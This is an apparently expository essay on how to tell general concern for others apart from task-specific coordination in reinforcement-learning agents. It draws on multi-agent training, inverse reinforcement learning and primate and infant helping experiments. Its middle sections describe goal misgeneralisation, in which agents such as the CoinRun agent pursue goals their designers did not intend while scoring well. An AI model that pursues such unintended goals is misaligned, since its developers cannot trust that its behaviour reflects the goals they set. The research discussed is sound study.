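# Measuring general prosociality separately from task-specific coordination in trained agents

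## Why success with a partner does not show concern for the partner

Prosociality is a tendency to act for another's benefit across situations, including ones where the actor gains nothing. Training artificial agents to work in teams might produce this trait, or it might only make them good at the team's task. In a simple case, two agents move about a small simulated world with a heavy gate across it. The gate opens only if both push at the same moment, and each agent earns one point when both have passed through. After long practice, they succeed at nearly every attempt. They walk to their ends of the gate, wait for each other and push together, and if one gets through first, it holds the gate until the other follows.

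The agent holding the gate earns its own point only once its partner is through, so it has a reason to do what may look considerate whether or not the partner's welfare affects its choices. The pair have certainly learned task-specific coordination, the skill of fitting one's actions to a partner's in a task whose reward requires it. Their success at the gate doesn't show what attitude, if any, they have toward each other.

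### How agents learn to work together

Agents of this sort come out of reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more of it. Training produces a policy: a rule that takes in what the agent observes and gives back an action, or a probability for each possible action. In the standard formulation, which Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, apply to teams of two, learning adjusts the policy so as to maximise the expected value of

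r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a point that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.90.

Training at the gate might begin with two policies that act at random. The agents wander and push the gate alone, which has no effect. Occasionally they happen to push together and get through, and the learning algorithm then makes each agent slightly more likely to repeat the choices that led to the point. Over many thousands of attempts, these small changes add up to a reliable routine. Because both agents learn at once, each adapts to a partner that is still changing, and the pair can settle on habits, such as who takes the left end, that a new partner would not follow.

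Designers can pay such agents individually, as when a simulated football player earns a point for scoring, or give the whole team a single score. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that a single score is appealing because it is often hard to work out how much each member contributed but easy to tell how the team did. *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* (2021) points out that individual reward is the more general scheme, since a shared reward is the case in which every agent's reward is the same. The gate is such a case because, although each agent has its own point, both agents always receive their points together.

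A shared reward does not by itself make an agent care about its partner. Each agent trains on a number that includes its partner's success, but nothing marks which part of that number is the partner's. As long as the two agents' rewards rise and fall together, a purely self-interested agent and a devoted one have reason to act in exactly the same way, so training does not favor either.

A language model may start a joint task with helpful habits that it learned in earlier training rather than from the task. Such a model is a network trained to continue text. Its developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further towards the kinds of answer they want. It becomes an agent when software turns its text into actions, such as running code or sending a message to another model. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli expects the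 propensities of current models to come mainly from fine-tuning for helpful and harmless behaviour. She doubts that much can be inferred from them about future agents trained for other purposes.

### What the score leaves out

A high score is weak evidence even of cooperation, meaning that one agent acts so that another can get on with the task. *Certifying cooperation* (Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts, 2026) gives an example from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of video-game battles in which a team of learning agents shares one reward. In many of the battles, a policy that receives no information about allies or enemies, only the elapsed time, still wins a fair number of games. Those wins are not evidence that the policy attends to its teammates, let alone that it wishes them well.

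Biswas and colleagues found a similar gap in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players fill pots with onions and serve the soup. They paired trained agents with people and counted how often one player's action set up a useful later action by the other, such as leaving an onion on the counter. Some kitchens require such actions, but in others one player can cook and serve alone, and there the teams could earn high rewards with very few of them. The human player may have made up for an agent that never adapted.

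The gate rules out this kind of solo success, as do some of the tasks that Molinghen and colleagues construct in a grid world crossed by coloured lasers. A laser kills any agent of a different colour that enters it, but an agent of the same colour can block the beam so that a teammate can pass. Their software can verify that a layout cannot be solved within a set number of steps unless an agent blocks a beam for a teammate, which earns no direct reward. Molinghen and colleagues count this as cooperation because one agent visibly enables another to proceed, and they deliberately leave intention out of the definition. By that definition, the agents at the gate also cooperate, whatever their goals.

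Failure does not show a lack of concern either, because an agent may be willing to help but unable to do it well. When Molinghen and colleagues tested trained agents on unfamiliar layouts that required help, the whole team got out in at most 0.4 per cent of runs, compared with up to 78.8 per cent on unfamiliar layouts that could be solved without help. It is more likely that the agents had not learned a form of help that carried over to new tasks than that they cared about each other only on the easier layouts. *CooperBench* (2026) reports a comparable weakness in language-model agents that write software, which did much worse working together than a single agent did with the same total workload.

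### Prosociality and altruism

Psychologists disagree about how to define prosocial behaviour, though almost all their definitions centre on promoting someone else's welfare. Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues, who compare humans with other animals in *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, also require the actor to bring about the benefit intentionally and voluntarily. The agents at the gate plainly benefit each other, but showing that either of them aims to do so would take further evidence. If we instead define prosociality as a tendency in behaviour, we can look for it in a program without first settling whether programs have intentions. This definition still requires much more than skill at one task, because the tendency has to appear across situations, particularly those where the helper gains nothing.

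"Altruism" is more easily misunderstood, because biologists and philosophers use it for different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* (Doris, Stich and colleagues, 2025) separates the two uses, neither of which implies the other. Behaviour is altruistic in the evolutionary sense if it lowers the organism's own fitness, which is roughly a measure of how many descendants it will have, and raises another's. Even an organism with no mind can be altruistic in this sense. Psychological altruism depends on the actor's motive. On the usual philosophical account, it requires an ultimate desire for another's well-being, one that the actor does not hold merely as a means to something else. A parent who wants a child to thrive for the child's own sake is a psychological altruist, but helping the child typically increases the parent's own fitness, so the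 same act is not evolutionary altruism.

The psychological sense of altruism is the relevant one for trained agents, though the word "desire" needs some care. Reward is not fitness, and when an agent gives up a point, we learn only that something outweighed the point in its choice. The agent might have been following a rule or expecting a later return.

### Needing a partner and caring about one

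Someone who wants an espresso and believes the best one is at the bar on Main Street will want to go to Main Street. This second desire is instrumental, because it exists because of the first and would vanish if the bar closed. Concern for a partner can also be instrumental, if an agent acts for the partner's good because doing so serves its own reward. An agent has final concern if it acts for the partner's good when doing so serves none of its other goals. A single agent may have both kinds of concern.

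*Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello, Melis and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which chimpanzees could pull in a board loaded with food. When a chimpanzee could pull the board in alone, it did so rather than open a door for a potential partner. When the task required two chimpanzees, it waited for the partner or even opened the door. Tomasello and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees were mainly interested in getting food for themselves and understood when they needed help to get it.

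The claim that an artificial agent has final concern is about what controls its behaviour, not about what it feels, if it feels anything. Voudouris (2026) provides a useful model for such claims by treating AI capabilities and propensities as dispositions, meaning tendencies to behave in certain ways under certain conditions. To measure a disposition, an investigator has to propose which features of a situation cause the behaviour, measure those features independently, and then map how the probability of the behaviour changes as they vary. For concern, the relevant features are the partner's welfare and the agent's own stake in it. These two never vary separately in the gate task, so more successes there would provide no further evidence of concern.

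A trained agent's concern for others could be final even though the agent acquired it through reward. The philosophers Piccinini and Schulz, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, consider the same question for living things. Reward learning, an ancient mechanism present even in sea slugs, can give an organism new desires as well as new habits. If it produces an ultimate desire for someone else's well-being, Piccinini and Schulz see something egoistic in that history, because the organism has the desire only as a result of having benefited from it. They still classify the desire as a form of altruism, which they call "non-classical". On the standard account, the origin of an ultimate desire is irrelevant to whether it is altruistic. For predicting what an agent will do next, its history matters less than whether its concern still depends on reward.

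*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) discusses a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents built by OpenAI appeared to sacrifice their own chances of success for the benefit of the group. Perhaps training had made the agents value the group's success for its own sake, or perhaps each agent acted as if its own preferences would be served by similar agents succeeding. Perrault and Wilder judge that the public evidence would hardly settle which explanation is right. An agent that values its group's success for its own sake should keep helping a copy of itself even when the copy's reward is opposed to its own, whereas an agent that helps copies because they share its goals should stop once their interests diverge. Developers would also look to different parts of training for the source of the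 behaviour, depending on the explanation.

### Could need turn into care?

Tomasello and colleagues propose, in their interdependence hypothesis, that human prosociality grew out of obligate collaborative foraging, in which people could not get enough food without working together. Interdependence means that how well each individual does depends on what the others do. During a hunt, helping a partner mend a broken spear benefits the helper immediately by improving the chance of a kill. Between hunts, helping a possible future partner can still benefit the helper, provided that sB > C, where C is what the helper loses, B is what the recipient gains, and s is the helper's stake in having the recipient alive and ready to collaborate. In an example they admit is fanciful, if a partner's survival will bring the helper 1.3 extra offspring, giving up 1.2 to save the partner still leaves the helper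 better off. They argue that people living under such conditions came to want to help those they depended on, and that this motive then spread to group life in general.

By analogy, agents trained on enough tasks like the gate might become prosocial in general without anyone intending it, but there are reasons to doubt the analogy. Even for humans the hypothesis has rivals. Hawkes (2012), in *Stag hunts or rearing environments?*, finds problems with the foraging explanation and favours one based on the distinctive way our ancestors raised their young. Interdependence may also produce only narrow concern. *Despotism promotes dyadic cooperation through enhanced interdependencies in non-human primate societies*, a study of six macaque species, found plenty of cooperation between pairs in despotic societies, but each animal restricted it to a few partners. Finally, the evolutionary argument assumes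 that the helper will need the partner again. If an attempt at the gate ends as soon as both agents are through, and nothing that happens to the partner afterwards affects the other's reward, then s is zero from then on and training puts no pressure on either agent to help further. Concern might still spread beyond the task as a by-product of how networks generalise, but that mechanism would differ from the one Tomasello and colleagues describe.

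Whether training in interdependent tasks makes agents generally prosocial is therefore an empirical question. It has to be tested with a measure independent of the training task, because agents can earn full marks on that task with or without concern for their partners. The evidence begins with the reasoning behind removing the need for a partner and with tests on animals and people. It continues with trained agents that meet unfamiliar co-players or face tasks designed to separate willingness from competence. Further evidence comes from agents built with a known concern for others, sharing games given to language models, and measurements inside the networks.

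## What each kind of agent would do once the partner is no longer needed

An agent's concern for its partner is easier to test once it has a number attached. The other-regarding weight, w, is how much one unit of the partner's payoff counts in the agent's choices, relative to one unit of its own. An agent with w = 0 ignores the partner's payoff, and an agent with w = 1 counts it as fully as its own. A negative w means that the agent prefers its partner to do badly. In the simplest model, the agent picks whichever action gives the highest value of

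own payoff + w × partner's payoff.

### Why training leaves the weight open

Suppose that pushing the gate costs an agent 1 point and that getting through pays each agent 4. When the partner is already pushing, an agent that joins in spends 1 and earns 4, and it also brings its partner 4. Joining in therefore beats standing still by

(4 − 1) + 4w = 3 + 4w.

This sum is 3 for an agent with w = 0 and 7 for an agent with w = 1, so both push. It is positive for every w above −0.75, so even an agent slightly hostile to its partner would push. We can therefore infer almost nothing about w from success at the gate.

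Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, runs into the same difficulty. An observer cannot identify the true reward function from behaviour in a single fixed environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from this known result and let the observer choose the environments. An observer who can freely change how actions lead from one state to the next needs only a few experiments to reconstruct the reward function as far as theory allows. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents whose objective includes a bonus for acting somewhat randomly. They prove that an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, from behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. For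 agents at the gate, the remedy is to build a situation in which different values of w lead to different actions.

### A choice that depends on the weight

In one such situation, the agent already has its food, and it can pay a cost c = 1 to give its partner a benefit b = 3. It helps if

w·b + v > c,

where v is the future return it expects from the partner. If the two will never meet again, v is zero and the agent helps only if w is above 1/3.

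The tester can narrow the estimate by varying b and c. If the agent helps at a cost of 1, the tester can raise the cost to 2, where only an agent with w above 2/3 would still help. If the agent refuses, w lies between 1/3 and 2/3, and an offer with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1 shows whether w is above or below 1/2. Trained policies often choose with some randomness, so the tester repeats each offer and looks for the cost at which the agent helps about half the time.

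The same method can sometimes separate w from v even when the agent expects a return. The most the agent will give up is w·b + v, so plotting that maximum against b gives a line with slope w and intercept v. For example, an agent that gives up at most 2 when the partner gains 3, and at most 3 when the partner gains 6, has a w of 1/3 and expects a return of 1. This works only if the return doesn't depend on how much the partner gains. In the rule that Tomasello and colleagues propose for early human foragers, sB > C, the return grows with the benefit. If v equals s·b, the agent helps when (w + s)·b exceeds c, so varying b and c can't separate w, its concern for the partner, from s, its stake in the partner's survival. The tester then has to remove any future in which the agent could benefit from the partner, and the agent has to be able to tell that no such future remains.

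Economists have done this with people. In *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, Reuben and Suetens (2011) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, and recorded how the same person behaved with and without future interaction. In the working-paper version, the most common motive for cooperating was strategic in two different groups of subjects. A tester who had watched only the rounds with future interaction would have mistaken much of that cooperation for goodwill.

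### Five agents with the same training record

An agent that still helps when v is zero may have reasons other than concern for its partner. At least five kinds of agent could get the maximum score at the gate.

A specialist has learned only the joint task. Whenever another agent is near, a habitual agent repeats the actions that used to precede reward, such as walking over and holding something open. An investing agent keeps its partner in good shape because it will need the partner later. A role-following agent follows an instruction, such as "assist your teammate", or a role it learned in training. A concerned agent gives weight to the partner's welfare.

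The table shows what each kind of agent would do in six situations that training at the gate did not include. In each situation, the agent has finished its own task, can see what is going on, and is able to help, but helping would leave it worse off.

| Situation | Specialist | Habitual agent | Investing agent | Role-following agent | Concerned agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner is absent | Waits at the gate or does nothing | Does nothing, because nobody is near | Prepares for the partner's return, if it expects one | Carries on with any duty that needs no partner | Acts only if the benefit will still reach the partner |
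| The partner is present but not in need | Ignores it | Goes through the motions of helping | Gives only if a gift now will bring a return | Helps if the instruction makes no mention of need | Keeps its points |
| The partner is in need and about to leave for good | Ignores it | Helps if the scene resembles training | Stops helping | Helps if the instruction covers the case | Helps if w·b exceeds c |
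| A better partner is available | Works with whichever one gets the task done | Acts near whichever one is closest | Drops the old partner and invests in the new one | Stays with the partner it was told to assist | May change partners for the task, but still helps the old one when it is in need |
| The partner wants something unlike the training goal | Heads for the gate as usual | Repeats the old helping action, useful or not | Helps if that will bring a return | Follows the wording of the instruction | Helps the partner get what it wants |
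| Someone else is about to help the partner | Ignores it | Helps anyway | Stands back, unless only the actual helper gets a return | Helps anyway, unless its instruction is only to make sure the partner is all right | Stands back |

No single row is enough to tell the agents apart. Testing with a partner that is about to leave for good identifies the investing agent, but the habitual and role-following agents may go on helping just as the concerned agent does. Testing with a partner that needs nothing then identifies the habitual agent. The role-following agent is the hardest to distinguish from the concerned one, because an instruction can be as broad as "do whatever is best for your teammate", and an agent that followed it perfectly would match the concerned agent in every row. To separate the two, the tester would have to withdraw the instruction or replace it with an opposite one.

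Some of the behavior predicted for the concerned agent looks rather cold. It may leave its old partner for a more capable one, since it can give weight to someone's welfare without working with them. It also doesn't step in when other help is on the way. An agent that hurried to get there first would be puzzling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar human desire, to be the one who relieves a friend's suffering, which some philosophers find hard to class as either self-interested or altruistic.

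Real agents may also be mixtures of these kinds. An agent with w = 0.2 and a strong habit of approaching partners would help in more rows than its concern alone would explain, so the size of the effect in each row matters as well as its direction.

### Different goals behind the same behaviour

This ambiguity has shown up in experiments with single agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which during training was always at the far right, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.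 The agent had learned to go right, which took the same actions as getting the coin in every training level.

They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its reward specified. They connect it with what Amin and Singh call experimental unidentifiability, in which observed behaviour is optimal under two reward functions that would favour different behaviour in some situation the observer has not yet seen. The gate agents with w = 0 and w = 1 are in this position.

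*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes, in one example, an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. In training, it could find the order by following an expert bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following it and lost more and more points, although it could observe its own losses. During training, the agent had looked as if it was learning from a well-informed companion, but the test suggests it was closer to the habitual agent in the table, with a tendency to follow whichever partner was present.

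In two other experiments, agents kept pursuing something that had been useful only as a means, which bears on whether needing a partner could turn into caring about one. Langosco and colleagues built a maze with keys and chests, in which the agent earned points only for opening chests and used up a key on each. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were now useless. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. The training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent went on gathering shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result.

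An agent that has always needed its partner to get through the gate might likewise come to value the partner's passage for its own sake. It would then hold the gate open even for a partner about to leave for good, so by the definition of final concern it would have moved somewhat beyond merely needing the partner. But its goal would be as narrow as collecting keys, and it might keep ushering the partner through even if the partner preferred to stay on this side. The table therefore includes a partner that wants something different from the training goal.

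The order of training can also affect what an agent prefers. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a given shape and colour in mazes. Most of the agents trained on one object and then on another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could significantly change the agent's final preferences. If social goals behave the same way, an agent's record on its latest team task would be a poor guide to its concern for others, because some of its preferences would come from earlier training.

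Goal misgeneralisation is not inevitable. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels made the CoinRun agent much better at pursuing it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) suggests more generally that training methods may help to the extent that they put the agent in situations where the intended goal and its substitute require different actions. In team training, these would be situations where the partner gains and the agent does not.

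A tester also has to allow for accidental successes. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, reports that a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a simple baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference could plausibly have come from greater skill at avoiding hazards. Tests of helping need the same comparison with a baseline, because a policy that ignores its partner will sometimes open a door that the partner wanted open.

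None of these agents had a partner whose welfare was at stake, so the experiments do not establish which of the five candidates team training tends to produce. They do show that an agent can learn a goal its designers did not intend while performing exactly as they hoped.

### Means, ends and reasons for acting

The philosophical debate about altruism also relies on the distinction between instrumental and ultimate desires. According to the philosopher Brunero, Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson define egoism in *Unto Others* (1998) as the claim that all our ultimate desires are directed at ourselves, and altruism as the claim that some are directed at others. Some desires must be ultimate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, because otherwise each desire would be a means to another in a chain that never ended or that looped back on itself.

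Many ultimate desires are neither self-interested nor altruistic. The encyclopedia's examples include wanting great works of art to survive and wanting to do one's moral duty. Someone who helps purely out of duty is not acting from self-interest, but is not acting from a desire for the other person's well-being either. Similarly, ruling out self-interest in the role-following agent would not show that it cares about its partner.

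The weight w also does not show whether an agent values others' welfare for its own sake. It is closer to what social scientists sometimes call preference altruism, a preference for improving others' welfare at some sacrifice to oneself, which may itself be instrumental. A tester can treat w as a measure of final concern only after ruling out every further purpose that helping might serve, including any benefit from someone other than the partner.

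Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a definition of intention that makes this kind of testing more exact. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing that some other action would also cause the outcome would make that other action just as good for the agent. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were sure to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them. Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway, so its destruction is a side effect. Leaving out some detail about the circumstances in which the guarantee holds, an agent following policy π intends a set of outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

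expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y guaranteed,

and no smaller set of outcomes would do.

Under this definition, an agent intends the means to its goal as well as the goal itself. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were sure to arrive. For the same reason, a purely selfish agent at the gate intends its partner to get through. Showing that an agent intends its partner's success is therefore only half of the test. The tester also needs to guarantee the agent's own reward to see whether it still helps.

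Suppose one agent is through the gate and can give up 1 point to hold it open, and each agent earns 4 points once the partner follows. A selfish agent gets 3 by holding the gate and 0 by letting go. If the tester guarantees its 4 points, it lets go, because that is now worth 4 and holding is still worth 3. An agent that gives its partner's reward a weight of w = 0.5 keeps holding in that case, because holding is worth 4 − 1 + (0.5 × 4) = 5 and letting go is worth 4. It lets go only if the tester also guarantees the partner's 4 points, which makes letting go worth 6. By Ward and colleagues' definition, this agent intends both payoffs. They give a similar example of a donor who wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, but would keep her money if she received only one of these benefits.

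This test can fail to detect a small weight on the partner. With w = 0.1, holding the gate is worth 3.4 to the agent, which is less than the 4 points it has once its own reward is safe, so it lets go. It would keep holding only if doing so reduced its own score by less than 0.4.

Ward and colleagues also propose a version that relies on behaviour alone. If an agent changes its behaviour when an outcome becomes certain, that is evidence that it intended the outcome. The two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every change in its environment and changes its policy only for a strict gain. In CoinRun, the behavioural version implies that the standard agent never intended to get the coin, because it ran on to the end of the level even when the coin was directly in front of it. The same test worked on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and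 asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues conclude that the model had intended to get an ambulance to the user.

They also describe a case in which the method goes wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to the text's subject. Likewise, telling an agent that its partner is about to receive help changes the agent's input as well as the partner's prospects. A comparison message of the same length, but irrelevant to the partner's needs, would help separate the two effects.

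### Is all helping self-interested in the end?

In a story told in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, Abraham Lincoln was arguing that everyone is ultimately self-interested when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. When his companion pointed out the contradiction, Lincoln reportedly replied that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. A critic could similarly argue that the concerned agent is self-interested when it helps, because the partner's payoff is a term in the agent's own objective.

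The Internet Encyclopedia traces this argument to two confusions, one about ownership and one about the word "satisfaction". All my desires are mine, but they need not be about my welfare. Satisfying a desire only means bringing about what was desired, which may be somebody else's good. In the formula, every agent maximises its own objective, whether it is selfish or concerned, so the fact that it does so is no reason to think that w is zero.

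Lincoln's reply also contains a factual claim, that he helped to end his own discomfort. Someone who helps for this reason should be just as content with an easier way to end the discomfort. In-Mind's *Altruism*, an article by social psychologists, describes experiments that vary whether helping is the most effective way to reach the altruistic goal or a self-interested one. The psychologist Daniel Batson's studies did this by making it easy or hard for people to walk away. A tester could let an artificial agent block its view of the partner. If the agent did so and stopped helping, relief from the sight of the partner's need would be a good explanation for its earlier help. An agent with no memory would need a different test, because it would stop taking the partner into account once the partner was out of view.

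A critic can always suggest another hidden return from helping. If the critic specifies what the return is and when it arrives, the tester can remove it. Otherwise, the suggestion makes no prediction about what the agent will do next.

### Does a trained policy have goals at all?

Shah and colleagues define goals through behaviour, which avoids the more fundamental objection that a policy is only a mapping from observations to actions, so looking for its goals is a mistake. Under their definition, a policy's behaviour is consistent with a goal in a given setting if the policy performs that task well there, whether or not the network represents the goal or has any desire to reach it. They also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting. When they turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they count as a loss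 of ability rather than evidence of a different goal.

One can test whether it is useful to describe a particular policy as having goals. Langosco and colleagues looked at paths through a small grid world and compared the explanation that an agent was heading for some goal with the explanation that its policy had no goal in particular. The probability of the goal-directed explanation was 0.9999 for a policy that reliably went to where the goal used to be, and about 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got lost when its starting point changed. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

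Brown and Young tested for consistency on a larger scale. They scored each object using some of an agent's choices between pairs of objects, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time. The training had rewarded agents for reaching one particular object and did not require them to rank all the others consistently.

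The objection is right that there may be no single goal inside the system. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another, the critic, that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the agent passed through and kept going right all 114 times it reached it. "It goes right" predicts the agent's actions well, but it would be a bad description of the positions the critic had learned to value most.

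The same standard can apply to w. A tester can estimate w from some of an agent's choices and check whether the estimate predicts the rest, including choices about different kinds of help. If a weight of 0.4, estimated from gifts of food, also predicts when the agent will open a door or give up a tool, there is good reason to say the agent gives weight to its partner's welfare. If the estimate predicts only gifts of food, it measures only how readily the agent gives food away.

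## Helping and sharing tests in animals and people

Infants and apes, like trained agents, cannot explain why they helped, so researchers change one feature of the scene at a time and check whether the subject still helps. Some of their best-known findings looked like evidence of concern for others until another laboratory added a control condition, so the details of the design matter as much as the results.

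### Helping someone reach a goal

Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, tested whether 24 infants aged 18 months would help an adult they had just met. In one task he dropped a marker and couldn't reach it. In another he bumped into closed cabinet doors while trying to put magazines inside. Each of the ten tasks had a matching control in which much the same thing happened but caused the adult no difficulty. In the marker control, he threw the marker on the floor deliberately, so an infant who just liked picking things up should have done so in both versions.

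Each infant saw five tasks in which the adult had a problem and five in which the adult did not, so each condition of every task had 12 infants. In six of the ten tasks, infants performed the helping action significantly more often when the adult had a problem, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. They received no reward or praise. In 84 per cent of cases they acted within ten seconds, before the adult had looked at them or said anything, so they were rarely responding to a request.

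Warneken and Tomasello gave similar tasks to three young human-raised chimpanzees, with a familiar caretaker needing the help. When she reached for objects, the three fetched them 5, 10 and 9 times, compared with 0, 3 and 0 times in the control condition. They did not reliably help with the other kinds of problem. An outstretched arm makes a goal unusually obvious, so the chimpanzees may have been willing to help in the other tasks but not understood what the caretaker needed.

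The control condition makes it unlikely that the chimpanzees helped simply because they liked the objects, but past rewards could still have influenced them. They had been rewarded for handing over objects they already held, though not for fetching things that were out of reach. Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016), in *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, point out that occasional rewards produce persistent habits, which could easily carry over to a similar situation. If a reaching arm used to precede a reward, a chimpanzee helping out of habit would also respond to the arm and ignore an object that someone had thrown away.

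Other experiments are harder to explain this way. In *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) report that chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human with or without a reward, even when helping took some effort. The chimpanzees also used a newly learned skill to help another chimpanzee get food.

Tennie and colleagues tested a group of chimpanzees that had shown such helping before, using an action that could either help or harm. The actor could release a wooden peg while another chimpanzee, in a different room, tried to shake food out of a box. For six actors, releasing the peg unlocked the box, while for seven others it locked the box and kept the partner from getting the food. Actors in the two groups initially released the peg in 83 and 86 per cent of trials, and both rates then fell quickly.

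That result is weak evidence of indifference, because a later check suggested that the actors had not worked out what the peg did. Tennie and colleagues then let them learn by operating the box for their own food. The actors then released the peg 96 per cent of the time when it unlocked the box and never when it locked it. But when a partner stood to gain or lose instead, the two groups again did not differ. They released the peg even less often than in the first experiment, whether or not the partner was at the box.

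Tennie and colleagues attribute the early releases to stimulus enhancement, an attraction to objects that another animal is busy with. If they had tested only the arrangement that unlocked the box, a rate of 83 per cent could have been mistaken for generosity. Their sample was small, though, and other evidence suggests that chimpanzees do help others. In an earlier peg experiment that Kopp and colleagues describe, chimpanzees delivered more rewards when a recipient was present and asking for them than when there was no recipient or no request. This is selective helping, although they may have been responding to begging rather than to the recipient's need.

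### Sharing at no cost

The prosocial choice test requires less insight into another's goals. In *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members*, Silk, Brosnan and colleagues (2005) offered 18 chimpanzees two options. The 1/1 option gave identical pieces of food to the chooser and a familiar chimpanzee in another enclosure, while the 1/0 option fed only the chooser. An agent that gives its partner's payoff a weight of w values these options at 1 + w and 1, so even slight concern for the partner should lead it to choose 1/1 if nothing else affects the choice. As a control, the chimpanzees made the same choice with the other enclosure empty.

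In Louisiana, seven chimpanzees chose the 1/1 option 56 per cent of the time when alone and 58 per cent of the time with a partner. In Texas, 11 others chose it 48 per cent of the time in both conditions. No individual chose it significantly more often with a partner present. Position had a much larger effect. In Louisiana, the odds of choosing the 1/1 option nearly doubled when it was on the right. A preference for one side can hide a small w, so Silk and colleagues balanced the positions and compared each animal's choices with and without a partner.

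The Texas experiment also included trials in which one option delivered food only to the chooser and the other delivered food only to the partner's side. The chimpanzees chose their own food in more than 90 per cent of the trials in which they responded. This shows that they paid attention to their own payoffs, but it doesn't show that they followed what happened to the partner. Vonk and colleagues (2008) found a similar pattern using different procedures. All but one of their 18 chimpanzees were as likely to deliver food to an empty enclosure as to an occupied one.

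In *Spontaneous prosocial choice by chimpanzees*, Horner, Carter and colleagues (2011) replaced the machinery with coloured tokens. A chimpanzee picked a token from a bucket of 30 and handed it to an experimenter. Half the tokens earned food for the chooser alone, and half earned food for a partner too. Scientific American's *On the Origin of Cooperative Species* reports that 21 pairs took part, with the two animals facing each other through wire mesh. According to National Geographic's *Charity of the apes*, the chimpanzees chose the prosocial token about 59 per cent of the time with a partner and 46 per cent of the time without one. Partners who begged or stared at the tokens were less likely to get food, so harassment is unlikely to explain the result.

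The tokens introduced problems, though they may have made the consequences easier to follow. Tomasello told The New York Times (2011) that the results were uninterpretable because the control sessions came after the test sessions, and the chimpanzees might have tired of the prosocial token by then. Tennie and colleagues add that the experimenter wrapped the food in paper, so the chimpanzees may have learned to like the sound of more food being unwrapped. Horner and colleagues themselves could not rule out that partners returned the favour outside the experiment.

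Chimpanzees may also be drawn to whichever side has more food. *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees* reports that they were very slightly more likely to choose an option that fed a partner than one that did not. The preference disappeared in a condition where the selfish side no longer had less food, even though the partner still gained nothing from that side. Without this condition, a tester would have recorded a small positive w. The equivalent in an artificial agent would be an attraction to bright or valuable objects, whoever receives them.

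Whether helping means giving up food also makes a difference. In *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees*, mothers and their offspring chose the option that fed both 79 per cent of the time. When they could feed only themselves or only the other, they preferred to feed themselves. This is compatible with a w between 0 and 1, though the option that fed both also produced the most food in total.

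Previous favours also affect helping. *Chimpanzees provide benefits to conspecifics after receiving assistance* (2015) describes an experiment in which a partner gave up a payoff and passed the choice to the subject. About 75 per cent of the time, six chimpanzees then chose the option that also fed the partner, but they chose at chance level when an experimenter had passed them the choice. They may have been repaying the partner rather than acting on a general concern for others.

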